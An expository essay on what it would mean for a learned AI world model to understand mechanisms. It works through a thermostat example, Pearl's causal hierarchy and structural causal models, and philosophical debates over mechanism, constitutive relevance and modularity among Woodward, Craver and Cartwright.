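# What it would mean for a learned world model to understand mechanisms

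## World models and the difference between predicting and intervening

A world model is the part of an AI system that predicts how its surroundings will change. It usually takes the current state of an environment and an action and returns the next state, which *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) treats as the core of the concept. A robot with such a model can predict what a push will do before it moves its arm. The psychologist Kenneth Craik had a similar idea about minds in 1943. As Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts, he proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head could test alternatives there and pick the best. A learned world model is a neural network trained on recorded data until its predictions are good, without anyone writing down the rules of the environment. The network may learn those rules, or it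 may learn something else that predicts equally well.

Some learned world models predict pixels. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) classes as a "renderer", generates video frames in real time as a user gives it input. Others predict in an internal representation, a compressed code for the scene that leaves out most visual detail. One of these is H-JEPA, which AMI Labs released in October 2026. According to Science and Technology Daily's *世界模型* (2026), it raised the success rate of planning in simulated mazes from 18% to 73%. Language models may also gain implicit knowledge of how the world works as a by-product of training on text, though researchers dispute whether that knowledge forms a coherent model or only what Quanta Magazine called "bags of heuristics".

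The survey *World Models* (2026) found no universally accepted definition of "world model". Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, counted six different things called world models, including video predictors and engines for producing synthetic training data. World Labs also includes planners, which output actions. A workable definition is a learned model that predicts how an environment's state or observations will change, usually given an action. This covers most of these uses but excludes planners.

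Another disagreement, less about terminology, is over what a world model is for. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes models meant for understanding, which expose the entities, relations and mechanisms in a scene, from models meant for prediction, which are judged by how well they simulate what happens next. It treats this as a difference of emphasis, but a model can succeed at one and fail completely at the other, as the example of a home heating system shows.

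### A thermostat

Take a house whose indoor temperature equals the outdoor temperature plus the warming that a furnace supplies. A controller reads the outdoor thermometer and supplies the difference between that reading and 20 degrees. With O for the outdoor temperature, H for the heat supplied (in degrees of warming) and T for the indoor temperature:

H = 20 − O

T = O + H

When it is 5 degrees outdoors, the furnace adds 15 degrees, and when it is −10, the furnace adds 30. The house is at 20 both times. Substituting the first equation into the second cancels the outdoor temperature O, so T = 20 at any outdoor temperature up to 20, as long as the furnace can keep up.

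A world model trained on the records of this house will predict 20 degrees every day if it has learned both equations, but so will a model that always outputs 20. Both have zero error on old and new records, so ten more years of the same records would not distinguish them. If someone then switches the furnace off on a 5-degree day, the house cools to 5. The two-equation model, with H set to 0, correctly predicts 5 + 0 = 5, while the constant model still predicts 20 and is wrong by 15 degrees.

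*Approaches to causality and multi-agent paradoxes in non-classical theories* (2021) attributes a version of this example to the economist Milton Friedman. An observer who did not know how a thermostat works would see that energy use varies with the weather but indoor temperature varies with neither, and might conclude that nothing affects the indoor temperature.

A natural objection is that exact cancellation is a freak coincidence which a toy example can stipulate and the world will rarely supply. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, answers that control systems exist in order to cancel disturbances, and that they are everywhere: cruise control, body temperature, room thermostats. Kennaway simulated a more realistic controller, one that senses the quantity it regulates and keeps adjusting its output until the error is gone. As in the house, the regulated quantity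 was the sum of the controller's output and an outside disturbance. Over 1,000 simulated seconds the output and the disturbance had a correlation of −0.999, although neither acts on the other directly. The output and the regulated quantity, each of which directly drives the other, had a correlation of 0.002. Collecting more data does not change the pattern, and neither do small changes to the system's parameters. (The toy controller reads the outdoor thermometer only to keep the causes from running in a circle.)

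### Structural causal models and interventions

The two equations form a small structural causal model: a set of variables with one equation each, where the equation gives the variable's value from its direct causes and noise. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as four things together. There are background variables U, whose values come from outside the model; the variables V that the model accounts for; one function for each member of V; and a probability distribution over U. Each function has the form

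vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

where paᵢ stands for the direct causes (the "parents") of Vᵢ within the model and uᵢ for the background variables that bear on it. In the house, O is the background variable, H and T are the variables that the model accounts for, and there is no further noise.

Suppose a kitchen's temperature T is the outdoor temperature O plus the warming H from a stove. The equations T = O + H and O = T − H are arithmetically equivalent, but the second is false as a causal claim because lighting the stove doesn't change the temperature outside. Machine-learning researchers call each causal equation a causal mechanism. Philosophers of science usually mean something richer by "mechanism", an organised set of parts whose activities are responsible for a phenomenon.

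An intervention sets a variable, or replaces the rule that governs it, from outside the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes it as overriding the normal equation for that variable while leaving every other equation unchanged. For example, switching the furnace off replaces H = 20 − O with H = 0 but keeps T = O + H. This intervention is usually written as do(H = 0).

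Setting a variable to a value can have different implications from observing it at that value. Suppose the log shows a day on which the furnace supplied no heat. Given how the controller works, it must have been 20 degrees outdoors that day, so the house was at 20 as well. Observing H = 0 therefore implies T = 20, whereas imposing H = 0 on a cold day gives T = 5. An idle furnace indicates the outdoor temperature only if the controller, rather than someone overriding it, turned the furnace off. Brulé (2017) formalizes this distinction in *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships*, where conditioning on an observation stays within the original model and an intervention produces a new model with different equations.

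### Three kinds of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels. In Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, they are association (what will be seen), intervention (what would follow an action) and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise). For the house:

- It is 5 degrees outside and the system is running normally. What will the indoor thermometer show? 20.
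- It is 5 degrees outside. What will it show if someone switches the furnace off? 5.
- Last night the furnace supplied 12 and the house was at 20. What would the temperature have been with the furnace off? The record implies that it was 8 degrees outdoors (20 − 12), so the answer is 8.

The last question, unlike the one before it, depends on what actually happened. Without an outdoor reading, we can conclude from the equations only that an unheated house will be as cold as the weather. The record of a particular night determines what the weather was.

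The levels differ little in an example with only three variables and no noise, but they differ clearly in an invented medical case from Bareinboim and colleagues. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all of the resistant patients also have high blood pressure, and doctors tend to prescribe a certain drug to people with high blood pressure. Of the patients who took the drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But the drug does harm on average. If everyone were given it, 25% would survive, and if it were withheld from everyone, 40% would. The treated patients did well because most of them were resistant. A counterfactual question is how many of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug. The equations give about 2%. No experiment could produce that figure directly, because nobody can go back and treat patients who have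 already died.

Pearl holds that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues proved a precise version, the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost every structural causal model, data from one level do not determine the answers at higher levels. Records can still help predict the effects of actions when combined with knowledge of how treatment was assigned. An analyst who knew that the doctors chose whom to treat based on blood pressure and no other relevant factor could compare treated with untreated patients separately among those with and without high blood pressure, weight the two comparisons by group size, and arrive at the correct 25% and 40%. The analyst would have to learn how the doctors chose from a source other than the records.

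### Why the action input is not enough

Many world models take the action as an input, but they can still mispredict the effect of an intervention. In the house example, suppose a learner gets the full log, with the outdoor temperature O and the heat supplied H as inputs and the indoor temperature T as the target. Each outdoor temperature occurs with exactly one level of heat, and the two always add up to 20. The true rule T = O + H, the constant T = 20, and the rule T = 40 − O − H therefore all fit the log perfectly. If the furnace is switched off on a 5-degree day, the true rule predicts an indoor temperature of 5, the constant predicts 20, and the third rule predicts 35. The third rule uses the action, but its prediction is further from the truth than that of the constant, which ignores the action.

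Yu and colleagues state two conditions under which the effects of actions can be learned from records of them. Nothing unrecorded may influence both the choice of action and the outcome, and the records must contain the alternatives in question. The drug case fails the first condition if the analyst ignores blood pressure, and the house case fails the second. When such conditions do not hold, Kori and Russo (2026) call a forecast that takes an action as input "only a predictive conditional" in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*. According to Yu and colleagues, simulators and many tabletop robot set-ups meet the conditions because they record all the information available to the controller and all its actions. World models trained on videos of people generally do not, since a separate learned component has to infer the actions. An easy remedy in the house case is to switch the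 furnace on and off at random for a week, which would expose both false rules.

The constant model is still adequate for some purposes. If nobody ever touches the furnace and it never breaks, no other model is simpler or predicts better. Yu and colleagues likewise accept that visual quality is a fair target for a model built to generate video. The example also proves only that a model *can* predict perfectly without any understanding of what produces the outcome. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, says that conventional world models "need not discover why" an action has the result it has, which leaves open the possibility that some do. How often large networks trained on varied data learn the constant, or the equations, is an empirical question.

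### Two senses of "mechanistic"

A "mechanistic" world model can mean a model that represents the mechanisms of its environment, as the two-equation model does with the furnace, or a model whose own inner workings people understand. The second meaning comes from mechanistic interpretability, which *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) defines as a field that tries to identify the features, circuits and learned algorithms inside a trained network that give rise to its behaviour. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four uses of the word even within that field, from a strict one that requires a causal claim about the network to a loose one that covers all interpretability research.

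Neither property implies the other. The constant model only prints "20", so anyone can read its whole mechanism at a glance, but it represents nothing about heating. Conversely, a network with billions of parameters might compute T = O + H correctly under every furnace setting without anyone being able to find where or how it does so. Interpretability could in principle connect the two properties if researchers found the heating equation inside the network, but to know that it is the heating equation, they would also have to know something about the house. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that establishing what a model's mechanisms reveal about the world takes evidence from outside interpretability.

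The thermostat is simple enough that anyone can write down the correct equations and check a model against them. Nobody has the equations for a robot in a kitchen or an agent working on a company's computers. What would such a system have to get right, beyond its predictions, to count as understanding how its surroundings work? Can data identify the hidden causes, and if so, which data? Could testing the system's behaviour or examining its internals show whether it has learned the equations or only the constant? Perhaps any sufficiently capable agent must already have learned the equations. If an agent has learned them, can people better predict what it will do after someone switches off the furnace, and more easily stop it before it does something they do not want?

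## What philosophers mean by a mechanism

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science held that explaining an event means deriving it from laws of nature. Woodward, in *Explanation*, credits the most influential version of this view to Carl Hempel (1965). On Hempel's account, an explanation is a sound deductive argument with a law as an essential premise and a description of the event as its conclusion.

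A fact can be derived without being explained, as Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole example shows. When the sun is at 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and anyone who knows the pole's height, the sun's angle and how light travels can derive the shadow's length. The same trigonometry also gives the pole's height from the shadow's length. Both derivations are valid, but nobody would say that the pole is 10 metres tall because of its shadow. Similarly, a falling barometer lets people predict a storm but does not help cause it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science concludes from such cases that explanation is tied more closely to causation than to the ability to predict.

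Laws also fit poorly with what biologists do. For *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005) searched the titles of journal articles and found 302 that contained both "mechanism" and "protein synthesis", and none that contained both "law" and "protein synthesis". They also note that when cells use food, they consume oxygen and make ATP, the molecule that stores the energy, in a ratio of one to three. A biologist would try to explain that ratio, because citing it as a law would only describe it again. The explanation is that the main ATP-forming process happens three times in the chain of reactions that ends in water.

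### Rival definitions

From the 1990s on, a group of philosophers who worked closely with biology and neuroscience tried to define what a mechanism is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) treats Stuart Glennan's 1996 definition as arguably the earliest. Glennan defined the mechanism underlying a behaviour as a complex system that produces the behaviour through parts interacting "according to direct causal laws". He also required the parts to be robust, meaning that someone could in principle remove one and study it elsewhere. A gear easily meets this requirement, but some short-lived molecules in a cell may not.

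Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, objected that biology rarely supplies such laws. No law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA, for example. They defined mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from starting conditions to finishing conditions. Their definition is distinctive for its emphasis on activities. On their view, what penicillin does, rather than penicillin as such, cures pneumonia, and a description that lists only things and their changing properties leaves that activity out. They also wanted a complete description to have no gaps. If a biologist writes A → B → C but cannot say what activity one of the arrows stands for, the explanation is incomplete.

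Bechtel and Abrahamsen define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and how these are organised. Their example is the heart, whose chambers contract and relax and whose valves stop blood from flowing back. Under this definition, a structure is not a mechanism for everything it can cause. Justin Garson points out that a dolphin's fin can hook the animal into a fishing net, but biologists do not usually call the fin a mechanism for getting caught, because that is not its function. Bechtel and Abrahamsen were wary of describing mechanisms as running from a start to a finish, since many biological mechanisms respond continuously to the larger system around them.

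Glennan later replaced laws with generalisations that hold under change, and many in the field have since settled on a weaker definition that Glennan and others call "minimal mechanism". It requires only parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. Such a mechanism may work only once, serve no purpose, or have parts that cannot be changed separately.

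This definition excludes a lot, although some critics think it is so weak that it is trivial. It rules out correlations, and it rules out jigsaw puzzles, whose pieces are arranged in space but don't act on one another. Because it requires organisation, it also rules out things that are merely the sum of their parts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a pile of sand with a mantle clock. Swapping two grains doesn't change the pile's weight, but swapping two parts of the clock stops it.

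### Woodward's four clauses

Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, took a different approach and asked what a *model* must be like if it is to be an acceptable model of a mechanism. The main example is a block sliding down a slope. Gravity pulls the block along the slope with force mg sin θ, where m is its mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and θ the angle of the slope. Friction resists with force μN, where N is the force pressing the block and the surface together (here mg cos θ) and μ is a number that depends on the two surfaces. Subtracting one force from the other and dividing by the mass gives the acceleration:

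a = g sin θ − μg cos θ

Woodward's condition has four clauses:

1. The model describes an organised set of parts. Here they are the pull of gravity along the slope and the drag of friction.
2. Each part behaves according to a generalisation that stays true under interventions. If someone presses down on the block, N rises and friction rises in proportion. The generalisation has to survive only some interventions, and enormous pressure may well break it. The correlation between barometer and storm survives none at all: if a random number generator set the dial, the readings would stop having anything to do with the weather.
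3. It is possible in principle to change the generalisation for one part and leave the others alone. Grease lowers μ and does nothing to gravity. Weaker gravity changes g, and N along with it, but friction is still μ times N.
4. The model lets its user work out from all this how the whole would behave if the inputs or the parts were different. On a 30-degree slope with μ = 0.2, the block accelerates at 3.2 metres per second squared. Grease that cuts μ to 0.05 raises this to 4.5, and moving the ungreased slope to the Moon lowers it to 0.5.

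The interventions need not be practical, as long as the model correctly predicts what would happen if, for example, the slope were moved to the Moon.

An example from bacteria shows why Woodward preferred this to a list of basic activities or a requirement that causes pass on energy. *E. coli* makes the enzymes that digest lactose only when lactose is present. Otherwise, a repressor protein sits on the DNA and blocks the relevant genes. When lactose arrives, a molecule formed from it disables the repressor and the genes switch on. No energy obviously passes from the lactose to the enzymes, since the lactose only removes an obstacle. But enzyme production still depends on lactose, and the model predicts the effects of changing its parts. Bacteria with a broken repressor gene should make the enzymes with or without lactose, and they do. If lactose switched the genes on directly, breaking the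 repressor gene would not have that effect.

Woodward offers the four clauses as necessary, not as sufficient. They are also relaxed about what counts as a part. The pull of gravity and the drag of friction are not objects that anyone could remove and study on a bench, as Glennan's original definition required. This brings Woodward close to the machine-learning notion of a causal mechanism as a single equation. The second clause asks for equations that hold under intervention, and the third asks for modularity, the property that one of them can change while the others stay as they were. (How many real systems have that property is disputed, and Woodward doubted that the box diagrams of psychologists describe any.)

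### Causal histories and working parts

In 1984, Wesley Salmon distinguished between "etiological" and "constitutive" explanations. An etiological explanation of why a balloon expanded gives the causal history, such as someone heating it. A constitutive explanation describes what the balloon's parts did, in this case that its molecules moved faster and hit the skin harder.

A causal history can consist of a single cause. For example, smoking explains a case of lung cancer even if the speaker has no idea what smoke does to lung tissue. An explanation by parts, however, must describe what happens inside the system, because that is what the question is about. The ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, is therefore not an explanation by parts. It describes how gases behave when heated but not why.

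A robot's world model might correctly predict that a house cools after someone switches off the furnace. That is enough to give a causal history of the cold house, but it doesn't explain how a furnace heats a house.

### Which parts belong to the mechanism

Explaining a system by its parts requires a way to decide which parts are relevant. For example, only some of a roundworm's cells are involved in how it backs away from a touch on the head. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability, based on how neuroscientists run experiments. He argued that to establish that something is relevant, it is enough to show that it is part of the system, that some intervention on it changes what the system does, and that some intervention on what the system does changes it.

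*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) illustrates the test with ALML, a touch-sensitive neuron in the worm. An experimenter can destroy the neuron and see whether the worm still reverses when tapped on the head. The experimenter can also stimulate the neuron with a current and see whether the worm reverses without a tap, or tap the head and record whether the neuron fires.

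Couch objected in *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance* that such experiments provide only evidence that a part is relevant, not an account of what relevance is. Craver and colleagues largely accept this, and describe the test as a way to get evidence of relevance.

The philosophers Baumgartner, Gebharter and Casini raised a more serious objection in papers from 2016 and 2017, that the test is incoherent. As Craver and colleagues reconstruct the argument, an experimenter who wants to find out whether X affects Y must change X without affecting Y by any other route. But the worm's reversing is made up of neurons firing and muscles contracting, so nobody can change the reversing without changing some of those, just as nobody can change the total of a bill without changing an item on it. An intervention on the whole always affects some of the parts directly, and so cannot test whether the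 whole affects them.

Supposing that the whole causes changes in its parts does not help, because causes have to be distinct from their effects. David Lewis remarked, for example, that saying a whole sentence does not cause the saying of its first half.

Baumgartner and Casini proposed using this unavoidable coupling as the evidence. If every intervention on the whole also changes a certain part, the best explanation may be that the part helps make up the whole. Their account treats such an intervention as a common cause that reaches part and whole along separate paths. Gualtiero Piccinini objected to the separate paths in a blog post, *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*. He argued that pushing a shopping cart also pushes the milk inside it, and that this is one push, whatever we call the cart and the milk. Beate Krickel replied that Woodward's framework defines causal paths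 between variables, so two variables make two paths. Piccinini seems right about the cart and Krickel about the formalism, which suggests that the formalism was not designed for parts and wholes.

Craver, Glennan and Povich's own reply is that nobody in these experiments intervenes on the whole in the first place. The experimenter taps the worm's head, and the tap is the *input* to the reversing. The backward movement is its output. What lies in between is the mechanism:

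tap → … → neuron fires → … → worm moves back

On this reading, each experiment tests an ordinary causal claim. Tapping the head and recording from the neuron shows whether the input affects the neuron. Stimulating the neuron shows whether it affects the output. Destroying the neuron and then tapping the head shows whether the output depends on it. A part belongs to the mechanism if it lies causally between the input and the output. None of these claims involves a cause acting on its own parts.

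They had to add the condition that the activity the experimenter produces in one experiment must match, in kind and in range, the activity recorded in the other. For example, a light brush on the head makes the neuron fire somewhat faster, and extreme stimulation of the neuron can kill it. These results don't show that the neuron's firing is part of a mechanism by which brushing kills neurons, because brushing never makes it fire anywhere near as fast as extreme stimulation does.

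This repair answers the charge of incoherence, though passing the test is still only sufficient for being part of the mechanism. A part with a working backup could belong to the mechanism and still fail the test, because the worm would reverse without it. The repair also turns a question about parts and wholes into a series of questions about causes and effects, which a structural causal model can represent. Craver and colleagues assume that the reversing is the same thing as the process between tap and movement, but the experiments do not establish this.

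### The equations of the nerve impulse

A nerve impulse is a brief reversal of the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane, which travels along the cell. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for it, based on experiments with the giant nerve fibre of the squid. In modern notation the main one is

I = C dV/dt + g_K n⁴(V − E_K) + g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) + g_L(V − E_L)

Here I is the total current through the membrane and V is the voltage across it. The term with C is the current that charges the membrane, and the other three are the currents carried by potassium, by sodium and by a small leak of other ions. Each g is the greatest ease with which an ion can pass (its maximum conductance), and each E is the voltage at which its net flow stops. The quantities n, m and h run between 0 and 1 and turn the conductances up and down. Each has its own rate equation, which for n is

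dn/dt = αₙ(1 − n) − βₙn

where αₙ and βₙ depend on the voltage.

Hodgkin and Huxley found these rates by holding the voltage at a series of fixed levels, recording the currents and fitting curves to them. They then calculated what would happen with the voltage free to change. The equations yielded an impulse of about the right shape, travelling at 18.8 metres per second, compared with a measured speed of 21.2. This was a prediction, since they hadn't fitted any of the curves to a travelling impulse.

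Craver accepts that the equations predict well but denies that by themselves they explain the impulse. They describe how the conductances change with voltage, but not what in the membrane causes these changes. The exponent in n⁴ would make sense if four particles had to be in position before potassium could pass, and Hodgkin and Huxley had something like this in mind. But they warned that the success of the equations was no evidence for it, and that equations of a very different form could probably have described their data equally well. In Craver's terms, the model was a sketch of a mechanism, with a black box in place of whatever changes the conductances.

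Biologists later worked out much of the mechanism that is missing from the equations. Machamer and colleagues describe how a sodium channel works. A corkscrew-shaped stretch of protein in the membrane carries positive charges. A rise in voltage repels these charges, which turns the corkscrew and opens a pore. Hairpin-shaped stretches of the protein then move into the pore, where their charges let sodium through and keep other ions out. As sodium enters, the voltage rises further. This process is a mechanism by any of the definitions above.

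In *What Was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* (2014), Arnon Levy defended the equations, arguing that the model leaves out the molecular details on purpose. It explains the behaviour of the whole cell as the combined result of a great many small events in the membrane, and that explanation doesn't depend on how each event comes about.

Much of the disagreement goes away if we ask which phenomenon the equations are supposed to explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all mechanisms are mechanisms *of* some phenomenon. The equations explain well why the voltage shoots up and then falls back. Sodium flows in, which lets in more sodium, and then the sodium flow shuts off while potassium flows out. Because sodium and potassium have separate terms, the equations can also predict what happens when only one current is blocked. Tetrodotoxin, the pufferfish poison, blocks sodium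 channels but not potassium channels, and setting g_Na to zero in the equations correctly makes the impulse disappear. So at the level of currents, the model largely satisfies Woodward's clauses. But Craver is right that the equations don't explain why the membrane's conductance depends on its voltage, because that part of the model consists of fitted curves.

### Whether more detail is better

Levy and other critics, including William Bechtel and Mazviita Chirimuuta, took Craver's position to imply that adding detail to a model always improves its explanation. That standard would be strange, because the best explanation of a nerve impulse would then have to track every atom in the cell.

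Craver and David Kaplan denied in 2020 that they had ever held the "more details" view. They claimed only that *some* details are necessary, because a model that gives only inputs and outputs does not explain how the inputs lead to the outputs. A complete description would contain all the relevant facts about the mechanism and no irrelevant ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry supports their position and calls the "more details" view a caricature, but Craver co-wrote the entry and is not a neutral judge. The entry also criticizes scientists for often piling up irrelevant microscopic data in the name of mechanism.

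Machamer and colleagues also accepted limits on detail, noting that each field stops at parts it considers unproblematic. Molecular biologists stop at molecules and chemical bonds and rarely go down to quantum mechanics. They also use very abstract schemas such as DNA → RNA → protein and fill in the details for a particular protein when they need them.

Craver and Levy still disagree on a narrower point. Craver holds that leaving out a relevant detail may be useful but always makes the account of the mechanism incomplete, while Levy holds that the omission can itself help to explain. Very different systems sometimes behave alike because they share the same pattern of connections, and a diagram that shows only the connections makes this easy to see. Levy's view seems stronger here. If two cells with different channel proteins fire in the same way, a model that fits both shows that the difference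 between the proteins did not matter to the firing.

### One equation or organised parts

The two equations for the heated house, H = 20 − O and T = O + H, also meet Woodward's four clauses. The model has two components, the controller and the house, and overriding the controller leaves the house component unchanged. The model contains two causal mechanisms in the machine-learning sense, and both are correct.

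The two equations leave out most of the mechanism in the philosophers' sense. In a gas furnace, a valve releases gas, the gas burns and heats a metal chamber, and a fan blows air past the metal and into the rooms. If the fan fails while the burner stays lit, someone who knows the parts will expect a cold house and a dangerously hot furnace. The equations have no variable for the fan. They still give the right temperature if we supply the heat that reaches the rooms, but we cannot use them to work out how a broken fan changes that heat.

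A modeller could add variables for the valve, the flame and the fan, with an equation for each. That closes part of the gap, and Craver, Glennan and Povich's reply suggests which variables to add: those on the path from the controller's signal to the warm air. But a standard structural causal model cannot state that these events together *make up* the furnace's heating. If the modeller also includes a variable for the heating as a whole, Baumgartner, Gebharter and Casini's problem returns, because nobody can start the heating without changing the valve, the flame or the fan. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most frameworks for causal modelling work at a single level, while explanations in neuroscience typically span several. A learned world model could have the correct equation for every room and thermostat in a building and still contain nothing about how a furnace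 works. That omission would matter as soon as someone used the model to predict how the furnace might break.

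## Whether mechanisms can be changed one at a time

Suppose someone removes the thermostat from the heated house and wires the furnace to supply 10 degrees of warming whatever the weather. H = 10 then replaces the controller's equation, H = 20 − O. The walls and the air still behave the same way, so T = O + H still holds, and when it is 5 degrees outside, the house is at 5 + 10 = 15 degrees.

This calculation works because the two equations are modular. In *Invariance, Modularity, and All That*, Woodward calls a system of equations modular if each equation meets two conditions. It must stay true under some range of interventions on the variables on its right-hand side, and it must be possible to intervene on the variable on its left-hand side in a way that breaks only that equation. An intervention counts as possible here if the question of what would happen under it makes sense and has a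 definite answer. For instance, Newtonian mechanics implies how the Moon's pull would affect the tides if the Moon were twice as far away, even if every physical way of moving the Moon would also disturb the tides in some other way.

The constant model, T = 20, fails this test. Together with H = 20 − O, it fits the normal records as well as the original equations do, but replacing the controller with H = 10 makes T = 20 false too. T = 20 looks like a fact about the house, but it held only because of how the controller behaved. Woodward makes this point for equations in general, and concludes that modularity distinguishes the causally correct set from the many others that fit the same records.

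### Hausman and Woodward's argument

The philosopher Daniel Hausman and Woodward argued in 1999 that a non-modular set of equations misdescribes the causes, or at least leaves some out. In the barometer example, one equation gives the reading from the air pressure and another gives the storm from the pressure. If every way of moving the needle by hand also changed the storm while the pressure stayed constant, these equations would be wrong or incomplete, because they give the needle no effect on the storm.

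Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, reports and disputes a further reason Hausman had to expect modularity. Hausman argued that the full cause of anything includes many helping factors and the absence of many disturbances, so two effects of one cause are unlikely to share all their causes. Changing a cause they don't share could then change one effect without the other.

### The carburettor and the toaster

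Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, thinks this is true of some systems and false of many others, especially compact machines. The main example in Cartwright's *Causation* is the carburettor, which mixes petrol with air before an engine burns it. Four causal laws govern the amount of petrol in its chamber:

- The petrol in the chamber depends on the airflow, the pumped petrol and the petrol leaving a part called the emulsion tube.
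- The airflow depends on the air pressure in the chamber.
- The petrol leaving the tube depends on the petrol in it and on the air pressure.
- The air pressure depends on the suction of the pistons and the setting of the throttle.

The coefficients in each law all depend on the shape of the chamber. An engineer who wants more acceleration might widen the venturi, the narrow passage for air, to let more petrol in. But this also changes the drop in air pressure that sucks the petrol out, so the attempt would probably backfire. Cartwright points out that giving each causal connection its own piece of hardware, as in the circuit diagrams that Pearl uses to illustrate modularity, would waste space and material. A good design uses one shape for several jobs, so nobody can change one law by itself.

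The toaster is a simpler case. When the toast is done, a lever moves, pushing up the rack and breaking the electrical circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so nothing in a working toaster moves the rack alone. Woodward replies that someone could unbolt the rack or saw it off. Cartwright had anticipated this and argued that the bolt is part of what makes the machine a toaster of that design, not one of the causes at work inside it, and that the causal laws in question are the laws for that design. Woodward answers that the rack could still move without the lever, which is all modularity requires, even if the result is no longer a toaster.

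I think Woodward wins on the toaster, and a similar reply partly works for the carburettor. 

Plugging the emulsion tube would set its output to zero and leave the other three laws unchanged, which is all that Woodward's definition requires for that equation. But nobody can change one law by reshaping the chamber without changing the others. To predict the effect of a wider venturi, a world model therefore needs the chamber's shape as a variable in all four equations. Cartwright could object, as with the bolt, that the shape is not a cause within the system, but a mechanic would need it in the model whether or not it counts as a cause.

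Cartwright also notes that if modularity were part of what causation is, nobody could build a bomb that cannot be defused. Nor could anyone build a device sealed so tightly that trying to reach one step disturbs all of them. Woodward's weak sense of "possible" largely avoids this problem, since we can work out what the sealed device would do if one step failed, whether or not anyone can make it fail. But we can know that a system is modular in this sense and still know little about what people can actually do to it.

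Drug trials show the same gap between ideal and practical interventions. Giving someone a drug also makes them feel cared for, which may help them recover. Experimenters rarely try to give the drug without causing this feeling. They give the control group a placebo and subtract that group's improvement from the treated group's. Cartwright concludes from this practice that finding out about causes does not require changing one thing at a time. Woodward replies that the subtraction estimates what would happen if only the drug were changed, and that the estimate can be wrong. If the drug works only in patients who believe they are receiving it, experimenters will attribute to the drug alone an effect that also depends on the belief.

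Woodward concedes at the end that modularity may be a default assumption, like the visual system's assumption that light comes from above, which is reliable in most settings but sometimes false. A few machines are not enough to support Cartwright's stronger claim that modularity *generally* fails, but her examples do suggest that we should expect exceptions where engineers or evolution have kept the number of parts down.

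### Nearly separate parts

Many systems have parts that are only roughly separate. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) draws on Herbert Simon's observation that complex systems are often "nearly decomposable", meaning that their components interact much more weakly across subsystems than within them.

Two flats share a wall, and it is 5 degrees outdoors. Each heater warms its own flat by 14 degrees and the neighbour's by 1.4, so both flats settle at 20.4 degrees. If the second flat's heater fails, that flat falls to 6.4 degrees and the first falls to 19. A model that treats the flats as separate predicts that the first will stay at 20.4. This is almost right for the first few minutes, because heat takes time to cross a wall, but it is eventually 1.4 degrees too high.

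Equations that include the leak are fully modular. The simpler model without the leak is only approximately modular, and how close it comes depends on the strength of the leak and how far ahead the model has to predict. Weak links can also add up. A flat with six such neighbours would cool by 8.4 degrees if all six heaters failed.

### Which factor changes

Machine-learning researchers usually express modularity in terms of probabilities. If the noise terms in a structural causal model are independent, the joint distribution of the variables splits into one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

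p(v₁, …, vₙ) = p(v₁ | pa₁) × … × p(vₙ | paₙ)

For the house this gives

p(O, H, T) = p(O) p(H | O) p(T | O, H)

The three factors are the weather, the controller and the heat balance. Replacing the thermostat with constant heating changes only the middle one:

p′(O, H, T) = p(O) p′(H) p(T | O, H)

where p′(H) puts all the probability on H = 10. An unusually cold winter would change only p(O).

We can also write the same distribution in a non-causal order, as p(T) p(O | T) p(H | O, T). Replacing only the thermostat then changes two factors. The indoor temperature used to be 20 every day and now varies with the weather, so p(T) changes. It used to carry no information about the outdoor temperature, which can now be calculated from it exactly (O = T − 10), so p(O | T) changes as well.

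Two ideas associated with Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues build on this contrast. The principle of independent causal mechanisms holds that the causal factors can be changed and recombined without affecting one another. A stricter version adds that knowing one factor gives no information about the others. The carburettor violates the stricter version, because measuring how its airflow responds to pressure would reveal something about the chamber's shape, and therefore about the other laws.

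The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is that a change of circumstances usually alters only a few mechanisms. Some proofs about recovering hidden variables rely on it. But how many mechanisms count as changed depends on the choice of variables. For example, a power cut that stops the controller, the fan and the lights is one change in a model with a variable for mains power, but three changes in a model without it.

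The factorisation depends on the causal Markov condition, which states that a variable is independent of everything except its own effects once its direct causes are known. Suppose a chemical process works 80% of the time, and whenever it works it yields both a product and a pollutant. If the model records only that someone started the process, the factorisation treats the two outcomes as independent and predicts both together 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), when they actually occur together 80% of the time. Adding a variable for whether the process worked fixes this, but Cartwright holds that causes that act by chance and produce by-products can violate the condition.

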